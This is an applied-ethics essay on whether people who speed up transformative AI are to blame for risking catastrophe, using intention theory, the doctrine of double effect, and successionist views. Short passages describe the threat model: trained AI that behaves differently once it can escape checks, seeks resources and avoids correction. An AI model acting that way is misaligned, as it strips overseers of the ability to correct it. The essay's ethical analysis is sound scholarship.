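# Moral responsibility for the unintended harms of accelerating transformative AI

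## The question and the people it is asked about

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence powerful enough to change the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Many people are trying to make it arrive sooner. Some of them believe it could end in catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of human control over the future, and other people warn them that it could. Almost none of them want that. Whether they would be to blame if it happened, or are already to blame for risking it, is a question in applied ethics. The answer depends largely on how much it matters that they do not want the harm. Moral philosophers and criminal lawyers have long studied the same question in smaller cases.

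In the summer of 2025, an argument about this question broke out on LessWrong, an online forum with a long history of debate about the dangers of AI. On 27 June, Nate Soares's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025) urged people who fear AI to name the danger plainly. Soares had just written the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky. In a comment on the post titled *A plea for having the courage to morally stigmatize the people*, the psychologist Geoffrey Miller (2025) went further and asked critics to call the people behind the danger evil.

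Drake Thomas, who works at the AI company Anthropic on capabilities (making models more able, as opposed to making them safer), thought this unhelpful. Most laboratory staff, in Thomas's view, fall somewhere between unremarkable people with a vague story about doing good and principled people trying their best. Taking such a job usually breaks no moral rule, because the people who take it do not think it does the harm that their critics think it does. Thomas believed that working at Anthropic lowered the risk of extinction on balance, and put the chance that it was "a horrible mistake and immensely harmful for the world" at around 25%. (That is the chance of having made the wrong choice of work, which is not the same as the chance of extinction.)

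Another commenter answered that ignorance of the consequences often does not absolve people. Suppose you work hard to elect a politician you believe is principled, who then sells out and causes thousands of deaths. Or suppose your employer turns out to be running a scam, and your work helped take customers' money. The commenter argued that in both cases you bear some responsibility and should help clean up. The commenter also gave some legal examples, such as a manufacturer who is liable for a harmful product even after following every safety procedure, but admitted that these were a bit different.

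Thomas conceded the principle, writing that it was reasonable to accuse people at the major laboratories of something like negligence or wilful ignorance, and that this was plausibly the main moral failing of many of them. Thomas still objected to talking about the bad outcome as if the employees intended it.

Thomas had said that taking a job at an AI laboratory requires less of a failure of character than taking one at a tobacco company. Miller replied that tobacco kills about 8 million people a year, while superintelligent AI could kill about 8 billion, and that AI staff have heard the warnings, some of them from their own chief executives. Thomas agreed that the typical laboratory job had worse expected consequences, and that someone who shared Miller's beliefs and took the job anyway would show worse character than a tobacco worker. But Thomas thought it a mistake to judge people by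 a calculation whose premises they reject, and compared them to those who spread communism in the late nineteenth century, who were not unusually evil. Thomas added that failing to take the warnings seriously reflected badly on someone's character, but that most people would fail in this way by default. One reply was that most people do not, because they never seek jobs with so much power over others.

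While moderating, Soares raised the underlying question of whether a person counts as evil if they agree with you about which outcomes are good and disagree only about the project's consequences. He treated it as a tangent to his post.

### Why some experts expect catastrophe, and who the accelerators are

The worry starts with how companies make modern AI models. Engineers train a model on data until it performs well, rather than writing out what it should do. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) points out that this leaves more uncertainty about its behaviour than with traditional software. Training can reward good behaviour that the trainers can check, but it gives much weaker evidence about what the system would do once it could escape their checks. If a system far more capable than people had aims even somewhat different from theirs, gaining resources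 and avoiding correction would serve almost any such aims, and people might be unable to stop it. Soares complains that companies are trying to build machine superintelligence with very little idea of what they are doing. Nobel laureates, laboratory heads and some of the most cited researchers in the field see a real danger, and many leading scientists and executives signed a 2023 statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Others, including the AI scientist Yann LeCun, disagree.

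An accelerator is anyone who knowingly speeds up transformative AI by building, funding or advocating it, whatever they call themselves. They must know that they are speeding it up but need not believe that it is dangerous, so an engineer who thinks the talk of extinction is nonsense is still an accelerator. The term covers laboratory leaders, technical staff, investors, and advocates who lobby or argue in public for faster development. It implies neither praise nor blame, so Thomas is an accelerator and would remain one even if the work at Anthropic turned out to make the world safer.

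Safety researchers inside the companies are a harder case. Boaz Barak, who took part in the same thread, wrote that he takes the risk very seriously and works on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people want) at OpenAI for that reason. Miller counts such people among the culprits. Whether they are accelerators depends on whether their work brings transformative AI closer and whether they know it.

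Staff at the same company also disagree. In the comments on *safety researchers should take public stance*, another LessWrong post, two people who appear to work at OpenAI took different sides. One called racing to superintelligence before anyone knows how to make it safe "really bad" and wished that the companies could coordinate to avoid it. The other opposed a ban or a pause, but defended the colleague's freedom to speak. So "they do not expect the harm" will be true of some employees at a company and doubtful of others.

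### Four meanings of "responsible"

A gardener burns hedge cuttings on a dry afternoon. The wind carries an ember over the fence, and a neighbour's shed burns down. She only wanted to tidy her garden. Is she responsible for the fire that destroyed the shed?

That question contains at least four separate questions. Porter and colleagues, a group of computer scientists, lawyers and a philosopher at the University of York, distinguish them using a scheme adapted from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart.

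Someone may be asking whether she caused the fire. Porter and colleagues use a test from legal theory, in which a cause is a necessary part of a set of conditions sufficient for the result. The match, the dry cuttings and the wind were together enough to burn the shed, but the cuttings and the wind would not have been enough without the match, so her lighting it was a cause. The wind was also a cause, though nobody blames it. To be causally responsible, a person need only be one cause among others, so a single engineer among thousands can be causally responsible.

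The question may instead be about duty. She had a duty to check the weather before she struck the match and to watch the fire while it burned. People have such duties whether or not anything goes wrong. The York group adds that a duty should be achievable and should not conflict with a person's other duties. For example, a manager should not hold engineers to a deadline they can meet only by neglecting safety.

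For a person to deserve blame, Porter and colleagues require that she was a cause of what happened and was practically able to choose otherwise. She must also not have been "acting in ignorance", must have been able reasonably to foresee the consequences, and must have fallen short of a moral duty or of the care and respect that people owe one another. They do not require that she intended harm. A person can fail one part of the knowledge condition and meet the other. A gardener who never thought about the wind was ignorant of the danger but could easily have foreseen it. She has an excuse if blame requires actual awareness, but not if it is enough that she could have foreseen the fire. Thomas and the commenter who objected disagreed about much the same question.

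The last issue is whether she owes the neighbour repair, which could be an apology, money or help with a new shed. The closest match in the York scheme is legal liability. To win a claim in negligence, the neighbour must show that she owed a duty of care, that she breached it, and that the breach caused a harm of the kind the duty was meant to prevent. But a person can owe repair without deserving any blame. Strict liability requires no fault, and the law can make an employer pay for what an employee did.

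This weakens the argument from the deceived campaigner and the employee of the fraudulent firm. Both examples end with someone repairing the harm, and they show fairly convincingly that honest ignorance does not cancel a duty to do so. Establishing blame requires a further fact, such as the campaigner having ignored signs of corruption. Thomas could have accepted both examples, and the legal ones too, without conceding anything about blame. Responsibility as a duty to repair harm is also the least useful sense for the worst case. After human extinction nobody is left to pay or receive compensation, and a permanent loss of control by definition cannot be put right. Accelerators must therefore meet any obligation they have regarding these outcomes mostly beforehand, as a duty of care.

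It also matters what a person is supposed to be responsible for. Porter and colleagues distinguish decisions, actions and omissions from their consequences. No AI catastrophe has happened, so nobody has caused one, and under their conditions nobody can yet be to blame for one. But someone who accelerates AI could be to blame today for exposing other people to the risk. Similarly, if the gardener's embers land on wet grass, she has no burnt shed to answer for, but she could still be to blame for lighting the fire.

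### Wrong acts and blameworthy people

Permissibility concerns the act, here whether she may light the fire, while blameworthiness concerns the person, here whether it is fitting to blame her for having lit it. The answers often go together, but they can differ.

Suppose she first rings the local fire station, and the officer misreads the forecast and tells her that the air will stay calm. Given the real weather, she ought not to have lit the fire, but it would be unfair to blame her. (Philosophers who judge an act by the evidence the person had would instead say that lighting it was permissible.) Now suppose the day is damp and still and the fire is perfectly safe, but she lights it hoping that it will somehow reach the shed. Burning her cuttings on such a day is permissible, but we would still think badly of her.

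The same distinction separates two kinds of defence: a justification, which shows that the act was not wrong, and an excuse, which denies that the person is to blame while admitting that the act was wrong or leaving that open. Thomas used both. The justification was that the work lowers the risk on balance, which Thomas claimed only for Anthropic, adding that capabilities work at other laboratories was probably quite bad for the world. The excuse, offered on behalf of laboratory staff in general, was that they do not think their work does the harm critics think it does. A critic can consistently hold that speeding up AI is wrong and excuse a junior engineer who had good grounds for thinking otherwise. A defender can hold that a company's project is permissible and still blame a founder who never considered whether it was.

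The word "evil" adds a claim about character to these. One participant, whom Miller addresses as Ben, thought that most people at the big AI companies were contributing to an atrocity and were morally responsible for it. But he would not call most of them evil, because he saw doing evil as quite different from being evil, and he supposed that many of them would behave decently in other circumstances. Another commenter quoted the Talmud, where Rabbi Meir prays for the death of some hooligans and his wife Berurya corrects him because the verse is a prayer for sins to cease, not sinners. Miller found this too lenient, because he thought the companies pay people enough to make them ignore their qualms, which makes the wrong an individual one.

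Miller may be right about the pay, but that supports blaming laboratory staff more than it supports saying they have bad character, since careful people sometimes act carelessly. Thomas at first wrote mostly in defence of their character, and one can accept nearly all of that defence and still think they are to blame for what they do at work.

### Two arguments

The defence of accelerators, in its simplest form, runs from lack of intent to lack of blame.

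1. Accelerators do not intend catastrophe, either for its own sake or as a means to something else.
2. A person is to blame for a harm, or for risking it, only if the person intends the harm.
3. So accelerators are not to blame for catastrophe, or for risking it.

Premise 1 is true of nearly everyone concerned. The most likely exceptions are successionists, who think it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity. Premise 2 looks too strong, because if the gardener noticed the wind and lit the fire anyway, most people would blame her for the shed. A defender could instead claim that blame requires either intending the harm or expecting it, which is closer to what Thomas first said. But whom that claim excuses depends heavily on what "expecting" means. Someone who puts the chance of a disaster at one in four does not think it likely, but can hardly claim to be unaware of the risk.

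The case against accelerators starts from that awareness.

1. Accelerators speed up transformative AI.
2. They know that speeding it up carries a substantial risk of catastrophe.
3. A person who knowingly exposes others to a substantial risk of grave harm, without adequate justification, is to blame for doing so, whatever the person intends.
4. Accelerators have no adequate justification.
5. So accelerators are to blame for exposing others to that risk.

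Premise 2 fits the executives and employees who say the danger is real, but not those who sincerely dismiss it. To blame the second group, a critic needs a different charge, such as the negligence or wilful ignorance that Thomas conceded. Premise 4 is the one Thomas would deny, at least for Anthropic, and an investor who expects AI to cure diseases would deny it on other grounds.

The factual premises of the two arguments are compatible, since the gardener can want only a tidy garden and still know that it is windy. The arguments differ on the principle that knowingly taking an unjustified risk with other people's lives is enough for blame, even when the person hopes that nothing will go wrong.

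## What it takes to intend a harm

The defence of accelerators begins with the premise that they do not intend catastrophe. An engineer who wants AI to cure diseases can honestly say this. It is less clear for someone who publicly says that AI ought to replace humanity, or that it would be no great loss if AI did. Judging such cases requires an account of intention that does not rest only on people's stated aims.

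### Ends and means

Most modern work on intention descends from Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957). Anscombe begins with the idea that when someone acts intentionally, it makes sense to ask her why she is doing it, and her answer gives a reason for acting. In Anscombe's main example, a man is pumping water into the cistern of a house where the leaders of a murderous regime live. Someone has poisoned the water and told him so. He moves his arm up and down to work the pump, and he works the pump to fill the cistern and poison the people in the house, so that better people can take power. Putting better people in power is his end, and the poisoning and the steps before it are his means. He intends all of these, though he may take no pleasure in the poisoning.

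Anscombe then changed the story. The man still knows about the poison, but filling the cistern is his usual job and all he wants is his pay. If that is true, poisoning people is not among his reasons for pumping. He knows he is doing it but does not intend to, though he may still be greatly to blame. But Anscombe denied that people can choose their intentions by telling themselves a suitable story. If the poisoner had hired him to pump the poisoned water, then pumping poisoned water would be what he did for the money, and he would intend it however little he cared about the result. Likewise, an engineer hired expressly to build humanity's replacement would intend to build it even if she cared only about her salary.

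### Tests of intention

Michael Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) treats intentions as parts of plans, which makes them easier to detect. Bratman compares two bomber pilots who both expect to kill the children in a school. Terror Bomber intends to kill them to break the enemy's morale. Strategic Bomber intends to destroy the munitions factory next door and regrets that the children will die.

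Unlike Strategic Bomber, Terror Bomber has to work out how to kill the children, for instance by finding out when they will be in class. Suppose that moving some troops would help the war effort but would also lead the enemy to evacuate the school. Terror Bomber has to rule the move out because it would spoil his raid, while Strategic Bomber can order it. And if the bombs destroy the factory but miss the school, Terror Bomber has a reason to go back and Strategic Bomber does not.

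The legal philosopher Antony Duff proposed another test, whether the agent would count the plan a failure if the harm did not occur. It usually, but not always, agrees with Bratman's three tests. Suppose the enemy surrenders at the first sight of the planes. Terror Bomber has what he ultimately wanted and would not count his plan a failure because the children are alive, yet he set out to kill them. So the test has to apply to the killing as a step in the plan, not only to the final goal.

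Bratman's tests can also fail to detect an intention. A man throws a burning rag at his neighbour's shed, misses, feels ashamed and goes home. He intended to burn the shed, even though he did not try again. An agent who thinks a result will come about whatever she does also has no need to work out how to achieve it. This matters here because several prominent successionists call the rise of AI inevitable.

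A person can hope for a harm without intending it. If a gardener lights a safe fire on a damp day to burn her cuttings, and hopes that it will somehow reach the shed, she will be disappointed when the shed survives. But she has burned the cuttings, she took no step towards burning the shed, and she won't try another way to burn it. If she had moved the cuttings to the fence to make the shed more likely to catch fire, she would have intended the harm. When the tests conflict, it is best to return to Anscombe's question and ask whether the person acts partly for the sake of the harm.

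### The man in the cave mouth

Philippa Foot (1967) described a party of cave explorers whose leader, a large man, gets stuck in the mouth of the cave. The others are trapped behind him with a stick of dynamite, and they will drown in rising floodwater unless they get out.

Suppose they use it. They intend to blow the man out of the opening, but on a strict reading of the tests, they do not intend to kill him. They need the hole clear and have no use for his death. If he somehow landed outside unhurt, they would be delighted and would not try to kill him. Foot thought it ridiculous for them to say that they wanted only to blow him to pieces and not to kill him. His death seems too close to what they intend to count as unintended. It is difficult to say how close a harm must be to count as intended, and philosophers call this the problem of closeness.

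The rule that people intend whatever is necessarily part of what they intend is too narrow. The explosion causes the death, and causes are distinct from their effects, so under this rule the explorers would not intend the death. Another possible rule is that people intend whatever they know is bound to follow. English murder law uses a similar rule, since a jury may find that a defendant intended a death that he knew to be virtually certain. As an account of planning, this rule is too broad, because Strategic Bomber would then intend the children's deaths as well, and we could no longer distinguish the two pilots by what they intend.

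A few philosophers accept the strict result. John Finnis, Germain Grisez and Joseph Boyle argued in 2001 that a doctor who crushes the skull of a baby stuck in labour, to save the mother, need not intend the baby's death. But such a strict standard can excuse almost anyone. Jonathan Bennett pointed out that even Terror Bomber only needs the children to seem dead until the war is over, so by this standard he need not intend their deaths either.

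Warren Quinn (1989) suggested asking instead whether the plan works by involving the victims in something that harms them. The explorers' plan works only if something happens to the man, whereas Strategic Bomber's would work just as well if the school were empty. Quinn's question identifies what is suspicious about the explorers' excuse, though it does not show that they intend a death. It also helps with the case of AI.

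### Replacing humanity without ending it

Whether someone can intend AI to replace humanity without intending human extinction depends on which place they intend AI to take. A tenant who is replaced, for example, has to leave the flat but does not have to die.

Someone might intend to end human control without intending human extinction. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a polemic against utilitarians in AI companies, describes a compromise from the philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom in which AIs capable of enormous wellbeing get 99.99% of all resources and humans keep the other 0.01%. Someone who aimed at a future like this would not intend extinction, since humans survive in it. But if she also wanted the AIs to be permanently in charge, she would intend what this report counts as a catastrophe, the permanent loss of human control, though she would deny that it was a harm.

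The polemic replies that utilitarians forced to choose between humans and AIs would almost certainly choose the AIs. That may be true of some of them, but what a person would do in a forced choice is not yet part of her plan. Someone who would drive to work if the trains stopped, for example, does not intend to drive today. The hypothetical choice is better evidence of how much danger to humans a person would tolerate than of what she intends.

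A person might instead want a world with AIs and no humans. She then intends human extinction, because the absence of humans is part of her aim, but she need not intend that anyone be killed. *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres, 2025) distinguishes the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. In its example, a superintelligence persuades everyone to stop having children, and humanity dies out over 120 years. An advocate of that future could be sincerely horrified by a massacre. *Should The Future Be Human?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2024) draws much the same distinction, treating replacement as most acceptable when the AI did not want to replace people by force.

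Some people define humanity so broadly that killing every human might not count as human extinction. Torres notes that Bostrom has defined humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life", so an AI that killed every member of *Homo sapiens* could itself count as humanity. This definition doesn't change what anyone intends, because the tests apply to the eight billion people now alive, whatever they are called, and depend on whether the plan requires their deaths.

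The case most like the cave is that of someone who says she wants AI to have all the matter and energy on Earth and has nothing against people. She does not strictly need anyone to die, because she would be content if people could somehow live on nothing. But her plan requires taking everything that keeps them alive, much as the explorers' plan requires blowing up the man, so her denial that she intends to kill is about as convincing as theirs.

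### Wanting, accepting, not caring and not expecting

In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024), Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, uses "successionism" more narrowly than this report does, to mean foreseeing and accepting that AI will lead to human extinction within our lifetimes. Critch lists several attitudes that can lead to successionism, and they differ in what the person intends.

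Some people think humanity deserves to be destroyed, for instance as punishment for what it has done to the environment. If they act on this belief, they intend extinction as an end, and their plan would fail if humanity survived.

Others would sacrifice humanity for something they value more, such as a transhuman future or AI systems that they regard as humanity's children. Whether they intend extinction depends largely on how the sacrifice fits into their plan. A person who thinks that humans stand in the way, and works to remove them, intends extinction as a means. A person who thinks that the AI civilisation she wants will leave no room for humans, and builds it anyway, is in Strategic Bomber's position, because she knowingly accepts extinction as a side effect.

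Critch describes people who are indifferent to human extinction. They expect to die anyway and care more about their own goals, or their tribe's, than about what becomes of humanity. Their plans do not depend on whether humans survive, so they do not intend extinction, though we may well think worse of them than of someone who accepts it with regret.

Finally, many accelerators expect that extinction won't happen, though their confidence varies widely. Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, puts the odds of human extinction within the next decade above 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). On those odds, survival may still be much more likely than extinction. Hubinger's job is to make extinction less likely, so by Bratman's tests he intends to help prevent it. The tests don't settle whether it is acceptable to work at a company that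 takes such a risk.

One person can hold several of these attitudes at once, and be nearly indifferent to one outcome while caring about another. In the comments on Grace's *Winning the power to lose* (2025), Matthew Barnett, who is on the accelerationist side, wrote that he does not particularly favour humans over AIs in the distant future, but that it would be a tragedy if the people now alive went extinct or died of ageing. The deaths that a delay might cause are a large part of his case for speed.

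### Sutton, Page and Verdon

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, is perhaps the best-known scientist to speak in favour of succession. The mildest version of his position is in his own abstract for *The future of AI* (2026), a talk he gave that February. Sutton writes that AI can be viewed as "the inevitable next big step in the development of the ...", and that in that case people should embrace it. The abstract also calls for decentralised cooperation in place of control based on fear, and does not mention extinction.

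Others have quoted stronger remarks by Sutton. In Obsolete's *My Cover Story in Jacobin*, the journalist Garrison Lovely reports that in 2023 Sutton thought AI might push humans out of existence, but still urged people not to resist being succeeded. Lovely also describes a 2015 talk in which Sutton imagined everything going wrong and AI killing everyone, and wondered whether it would be so bad if intelligent life did not end with humans. AI Frontiers also quotes him on extinction, saying that if humans really were holding the universe back from being the best it could be, "I think it would be OK."

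The last two remarks are conditional. Sutton says how he would feel about an outcome, not that he is working towards it, and in 2015 he counted that outcome as a failure. If humans and AIs ended up cooperating permanently, nothing he has proposed would have gone wrong. His belief in inevitability does make one of the tests useless, because it leaves him nothing to work out. People can still intend to hasten what they think is inevitable, as an heir might hasten a dying uncle's death. But to show that Sutton intends this, we would need evidence that he does something in order to make humans disappear, and these remarks contain none. They show that he would accept extinction for a further good. His reasons are also partly moral. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he argued that treating powerful AI systems as slaves would be unethical.

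The evidence about Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, is much weaker because it consists of other people's memories of him. The best-known story comes from Elon Musk. According to a Business Insider account quoted by Astral Codex Ten, Page called Musk a "specieist" at Musk's 2015 birthday celebration for preferring humans to future digital life. Musk is not a neutral witness, since the disagreement apparently ended their friendship. The physicist Max Tegmark gives some independent support. In his book *Life 3.0*, which Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* cites, he recalls Page arguing that digital life is "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution.

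Later articles put it more strongly. According to Obsolete, Page reportedly dismissed efforts to prevent extinction by AI as "sentimental nonsense", and according to AI Frontiers, he told Musk that AIs should replace humans. But these articles repeat a story about the same quarrel, so they don't count as additional witnesses. The two recollections support the claim that Page welcomed digital life and did not think humans deserved special preference. They do not show that he intended extinction or even expected it, since one can want digital life to flourish without wanting anybody to die.

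Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who posts as Beff Jezos, founded effective accelerationism, or e/acc, in 2022. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes its central idea as faith that the universe drives towards more and more intelligent systems, and that people should help it do so by developing AI as fast as possible. Verdon has written that the movement "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". AI Frontiers quotes him as writing that anyone who wants more intelligence in the universe should not stay "perpetually anchored to the human form".

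By the failure test, Verdon is indifferent to biology more than hostile to it, because he would count a universe filling up with intelligence as a success whether or not humans were still part of it. Still, someone with this view has one less reason to slow down when a plan endangers people. Many people who use the e/acc label want only faster technology and would disagree with him.

Defenders of e/acc also say that critics leave out half of the view. Effective accelerationists tend to believe that markets will make AI benign, because companies make money by giving customers what they want, customers want to stay alive, and companies can't sell to dead customers. Wiping out humanity would also destroy a great deal of the intelligence and consciousness that e/acc values. The movement's founding text adds that conscious AI would outcompete AI without consciousness, so there is no need to worry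 about a universe of unfeeling machines. On this view, e/acc's lack of allegiance to biology concerns what would be acceptable in principle, and acceleration is unlikely to lead to human extinction by AI.

Someone who sincerely believes this neither intends extinction nor knowingly accepts it. But the belief is open to doubt, because the argument about customers works only while humans have the money. Critch describes a "machine economy" of industries such as mining, construction and manufacturing that could build and maintain machines without serving people at all, and he thinks competition could push the world towards it. He puts the chance of extinction by roughly this route at about 50%, in addition to a 35% chance from losing control of the first very capable systems. Few people would go that high, but he has a point that markets reward serving whoever can pay. If he is right, effective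 accelerationists are mistaken about markets, perhaps culpably, but they still do not intend to kill anyone.

It also matters what accelerationists mean by "doom" when they call it unlikely. Another accelerationist, commenting on Grace's post as lumpenspace, thought doom very unlikely if it meant a universe with no intelligence in it, and quite likely if it meant that humans would stop being the most intelligent species. The second outcome did not bother lumpenspace, who was glad that the australopithecines had not managed to stop evolution. So an accelerationist who puts the risk of doom near zero may not be counting a world without humans as doom.

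### How many people accept extinction?

At a symposium in New York in September 2025 on building a "worthy successor" to humanity, a researcher from a major AI company told a Vox reporter that it would be okay if humans did not survive at all, because AI trained on human writing would carry on the human spirit. Staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended, but their attendance doesn't show that they agreed. The researcher's remark shows that this view exists in the industry, but it is little evidence of how common the view is.

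According to AI Frontiers, Critch estimates that about 5% of AI professionals think humans should embrace extinction because AI will be fitter for survival and almost all species eventually go extinct anyway. He estimates that about 10% are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI will be morally superior and the universe will be better off with AI in humanity's place. In a 2024 post, Critch wrote that more than 1% of AI developers, and maybe as high as 10%, seem to feel okay with causing human extinction in the service of other goals. He based this estimate on conversations with hundreds of colleagues.

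These figures are weak evidence, mainly because of how Critch gathered them. He did not choose his colleagues at random, and a researcher known for worrying about extinction may hear about it more often, and from more unusual people, than others do. Remarks over dinner can be jokes or provocations, and striking ones are easier to remember. The number of conversations is a smaller problem. If he had put one fixed question to 300 randomly chosen developers and 5% had agreed, the true share would probably lie between 3% and 8%. The figures also do not fit together very well. If the 5% and the 10% are different people, they add up to 15%, above the top of his earlier range, although he may have changed his mind or counted a wider group.

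Critch's figures are also biased in the other direction, because people with these views have reason to hide them. Michael Druggan left xAI shortly after posting accelerationist opinions on X, and attributed his departure to his posts about AI philosophy. The figures are therefore best read as one well-placed person's guess that the view is uncommon but not negligible. They count people who say they would accept extinction, most of whom may have no plan that requires it.

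## Foreseen but unintended harm and the doctrine of double effect

Many people think that Strategic Bomber may attack the munitions factory, although he expects to kill the children next door, but that Terror Bomber may not attack the school. The doctrine of double effect is the best-known attempt to explain why. According to the doctrine, a harm that is impermissible as a means is sometimes permissible as a side effect. Accelerators who do not want a catastrophe might hope that the doctrine clears them of wrongdoing.

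### The four conditions

The doctrine goes back to Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian, who argued that a man may kill an attacker if he intends to save his own life and uses no more force than he needs. Catholic writers later made the idea more precise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* quotes a version that Joseph Mangan published in 1949. Someone who foresees that an act will have both a good effect and a bad effect may do it provided that:

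1. The act is good in itself, or at least neutral.
2. The person intends the good effect and not the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not the means to the good one.
4. The reason for allowing the bad effect is serious enough, given how bad it is.

Suppose that both pilots are fighting a just war, and that each raid will kill the same number of children and shorten the war by the same amount. Dropping a bomb is morally neutral apart from its effects, so both pilots pass condition 1. Even if he regrets the deaths, Terror Bomber fails condition 2 because he intends them, and condition 3 because they are his means of shortening the war. Strategic Bomber passes both conditions, since losing the factory will weaken the enemy whether or not anyone dies in the school. He must also pass condition 4, which he would fail if the factory mattered too little to the war to justify the deaths, for example if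 it made only buttons for uniforms.

Traditional Catholic teaching forbids killing innocent people as a means, without exception. Secular versions of the doctrine usually require only that killing as a means have a stronger justification than killing as a side effect.

Michael Walzer argued in 1977 for a further requirement that people who cause harm as a side effect try to reduce it, even if they must make sacrifices or face more danger. Strategic Bomber might have to fly lower, where he can aim better but the enemy can hit him more easily, or attack at night when the school is empty. The laws of war contain similar duties, such as warning civilians before an attack when circumstances permit.

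### An AI developer and the four conditions

Imagine a researcher who runs the training of her company's most capable models. She wants AI to cure diseases, and she thinks there is a one in ten chance that the technology she is bringing closer will lead to catastrophe.

Training a model is neutral in itself, so she passes condition 1. A critic may object that what she is really doing is gambling with everyone's lives, which is not neutral at all. But this describes her act by one of its possible effects. If we described Strategic Bomber's act in the same way, as killing children, he would fail condition 1 too and the other three would have no work to do. (The condition would matter if she had to steal data or break a promise in order to train the model.)

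She also passes condition 2, because she does nothing in order to bring about a catastrophe and would be overjoyed if it never came. She passes condition 3 because any cures would come from the model's work in biology, not from human extinction. A successionist whose plan requires removing humans fails condition 3, however much he regrets it.

That leaves condition 4. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against reading the doctrine as a permission to cause any harm one does not intend. For example, a doctor could stop the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine, and might sincerely intend only to relieve the pain, but she may not give it because that relief does not justify causing a death. Similarly, a pilot who shows that some civilian deaths were side effects has not yet shown that he was entitled to cause them, or that he is not responsible for them. The researcher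 has shown that she is not in Terror Bomber's position, but she still needs a good enough reason for what she is doing to other people.

The reason that justifies the risk has to be a reason for having AI sooner, not just for having it. If the same cures would come ten years later with much less danger, then someone who accelerates AI can count only ten years of cures against the extra danger, not all the medicine AI will ever produce. How much those years are worth is a large and separate dispute.

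Walzer's requirement applies to her as well, so she has to look for less dangerous ways of getting the same good. The 2014 edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* points out that as doctors learn to control pain with more careful doses, a dose that hastens death loses whatever justification it might once have had. A developer can lose her justification in the same way. If somebody works out how to get most of the medical benefit from narrow systems that pose little danger, a training run that was defensible last year may no longer be.

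Critics of the doctrine, including Nancy Davis and Alison McIntyre, argue that condition 4 is too vague and that the justification comes entirely from more specific principles. In medicine, for example, the patient's consent matters a great deal, but it is not naturally part of weighing good effects against bad ones. The criticism seems right in the case of AI, because the doctrine requires the researcher to have a good enough reason without specifying what would count as one.

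### When the harm is only possible

The traditional examples concern nearly certain harms. Strategic Bomber knows that the children will die, whereas the researcher thinks there will probably be no catastrophe. Strictly speaking, then, a catastrophe would not be a foreseen side effect of her work, and she might conclude that the doctrine does not apply to her.

The simplest solution is to treat the risk itself as the side effect. By her own estimate, the researcher's work exposes other people to a chance of catastrophe, and she can confidently foresee this exposure even though she cannot foresee the catastrophe. Condition 4 then requires a reason good enough to justify the risk, which may be weaker than the reason she would need to justify killing people. Catholic writers had already partly allowed for this. Peter Cataldo lists five things that bear on proportion: how bad the effect is, how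 far it depends on the act, how close it is to the act, how certain it is, and how strong the duty to prevent it is. A low probability and her distance from the harm therefore count in the researcher's favour, but the size of the harm counts heavily against her.

The researcher's case also differs from Strategic Bomber's in its good effect. The bomber's raid both kills the children and shortens the war, so we can weigh one result against the other. The researcher's good and bad outcomes mostly exclude each other, since human extinction would leave nobody to cure. In 1998 the philosopher Suzanne Uniacke discussed a case with this structure, in which a parent throws a child out of a burning building and the child either is saved or dies from the fall. If the child dies, no good result makes up for the death, and the parent can defend the throw only as the child's best chance. Likewise, the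 researcher cannot rely on the benefits of AI to compensate for a catastrophe, and has to justify the gamble by what she knows when she takes it.

The parent has an easier case to make than she does. The child would certainly have died in the fire, and the child who bears the risk is also the one who stands to gain. (Accelerators who hope that AI will cure ageing sometimes argue that everyone alive is in the burning building.)

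The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a further difficulty, about a surgeon who performs a dangerous operation on a dying patient. Defenders of the doctrine say that she foresees the risk of killing him but does not intend it. The entry replies that she does intend to impose a risk of death, because she tries to save him by replacing a higher risk with a lower one. But she would be delighted if the operation turned out to be perfectly safe, which suggests that she intends the operation and not its dangers. The entry is still right that she is justified because the patient is safer with the operation than without it.

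Drake Thomas defends working at Anthropic on the grounds that it lowers the risk of extinction on balance. His defence has the same form as the surgeon's, with building powerful models in place of the operation. It succeeds only if the work does lower the risk, or at least if there is good reason to think so. That Anthropic's staff do not want anyone to die does not strengthen it. One difference between the cases is that the surgeon normally has the patient's consent.

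The doctrine is less clear in its application when the harm comes through someone else's choices. Scientists call research "dual-use" when other people could use the results to do harm, as with work on dangerous viruses. Uniacke, in *The Doctrine of Double Effect and the Ethics of Dual Use*, notes that several writers assume such cases are instances of double effect, and asks whether the doctrine is relevant to them at all. Someone who accelerates AI could cause a catastrophe in this way, if terrorists misuse a model, or more directly, if the model escapes human control. In both cases she intends no harm and has to give a reason for taking the risk.

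### Quinn's restatement

Warren Quinn answered the problem of closeness by restating the whole doctrine so that it does not depend on whether the agent intends the harm itself. He distinguished between direct and indirect ways of harming people. In direct agency, the agent deliberately involves the victims in something because their involvement serves his purpose, and they come to harm at least partly as a result. In indirect agency, the agent either intends nothing for the victims or intends something that does not contribute to their harm.

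Terror Bomber is a direct agent even in Bennett's version, where he only needs the children to seem dead. He needs something to happen to them, and what he does to bring it about kills them. Strategic Bomber is an indirect agent. Quinn thought direct agency was worse because the agent treats other people as material for his own purposes. He did not ban it outright, but he required a larger benefit to justify harming people directly than to justify doing the same harm indirectly.

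Quinn also distinguished two kinds of direct agency. An opportunistic agent gains something from the victim's presence, as Terror Bomber does. An eliminative agent wants to remove an obstacle that the victim presents, as the cave explorers do. He thought the opportunistic kind was harder to justify.

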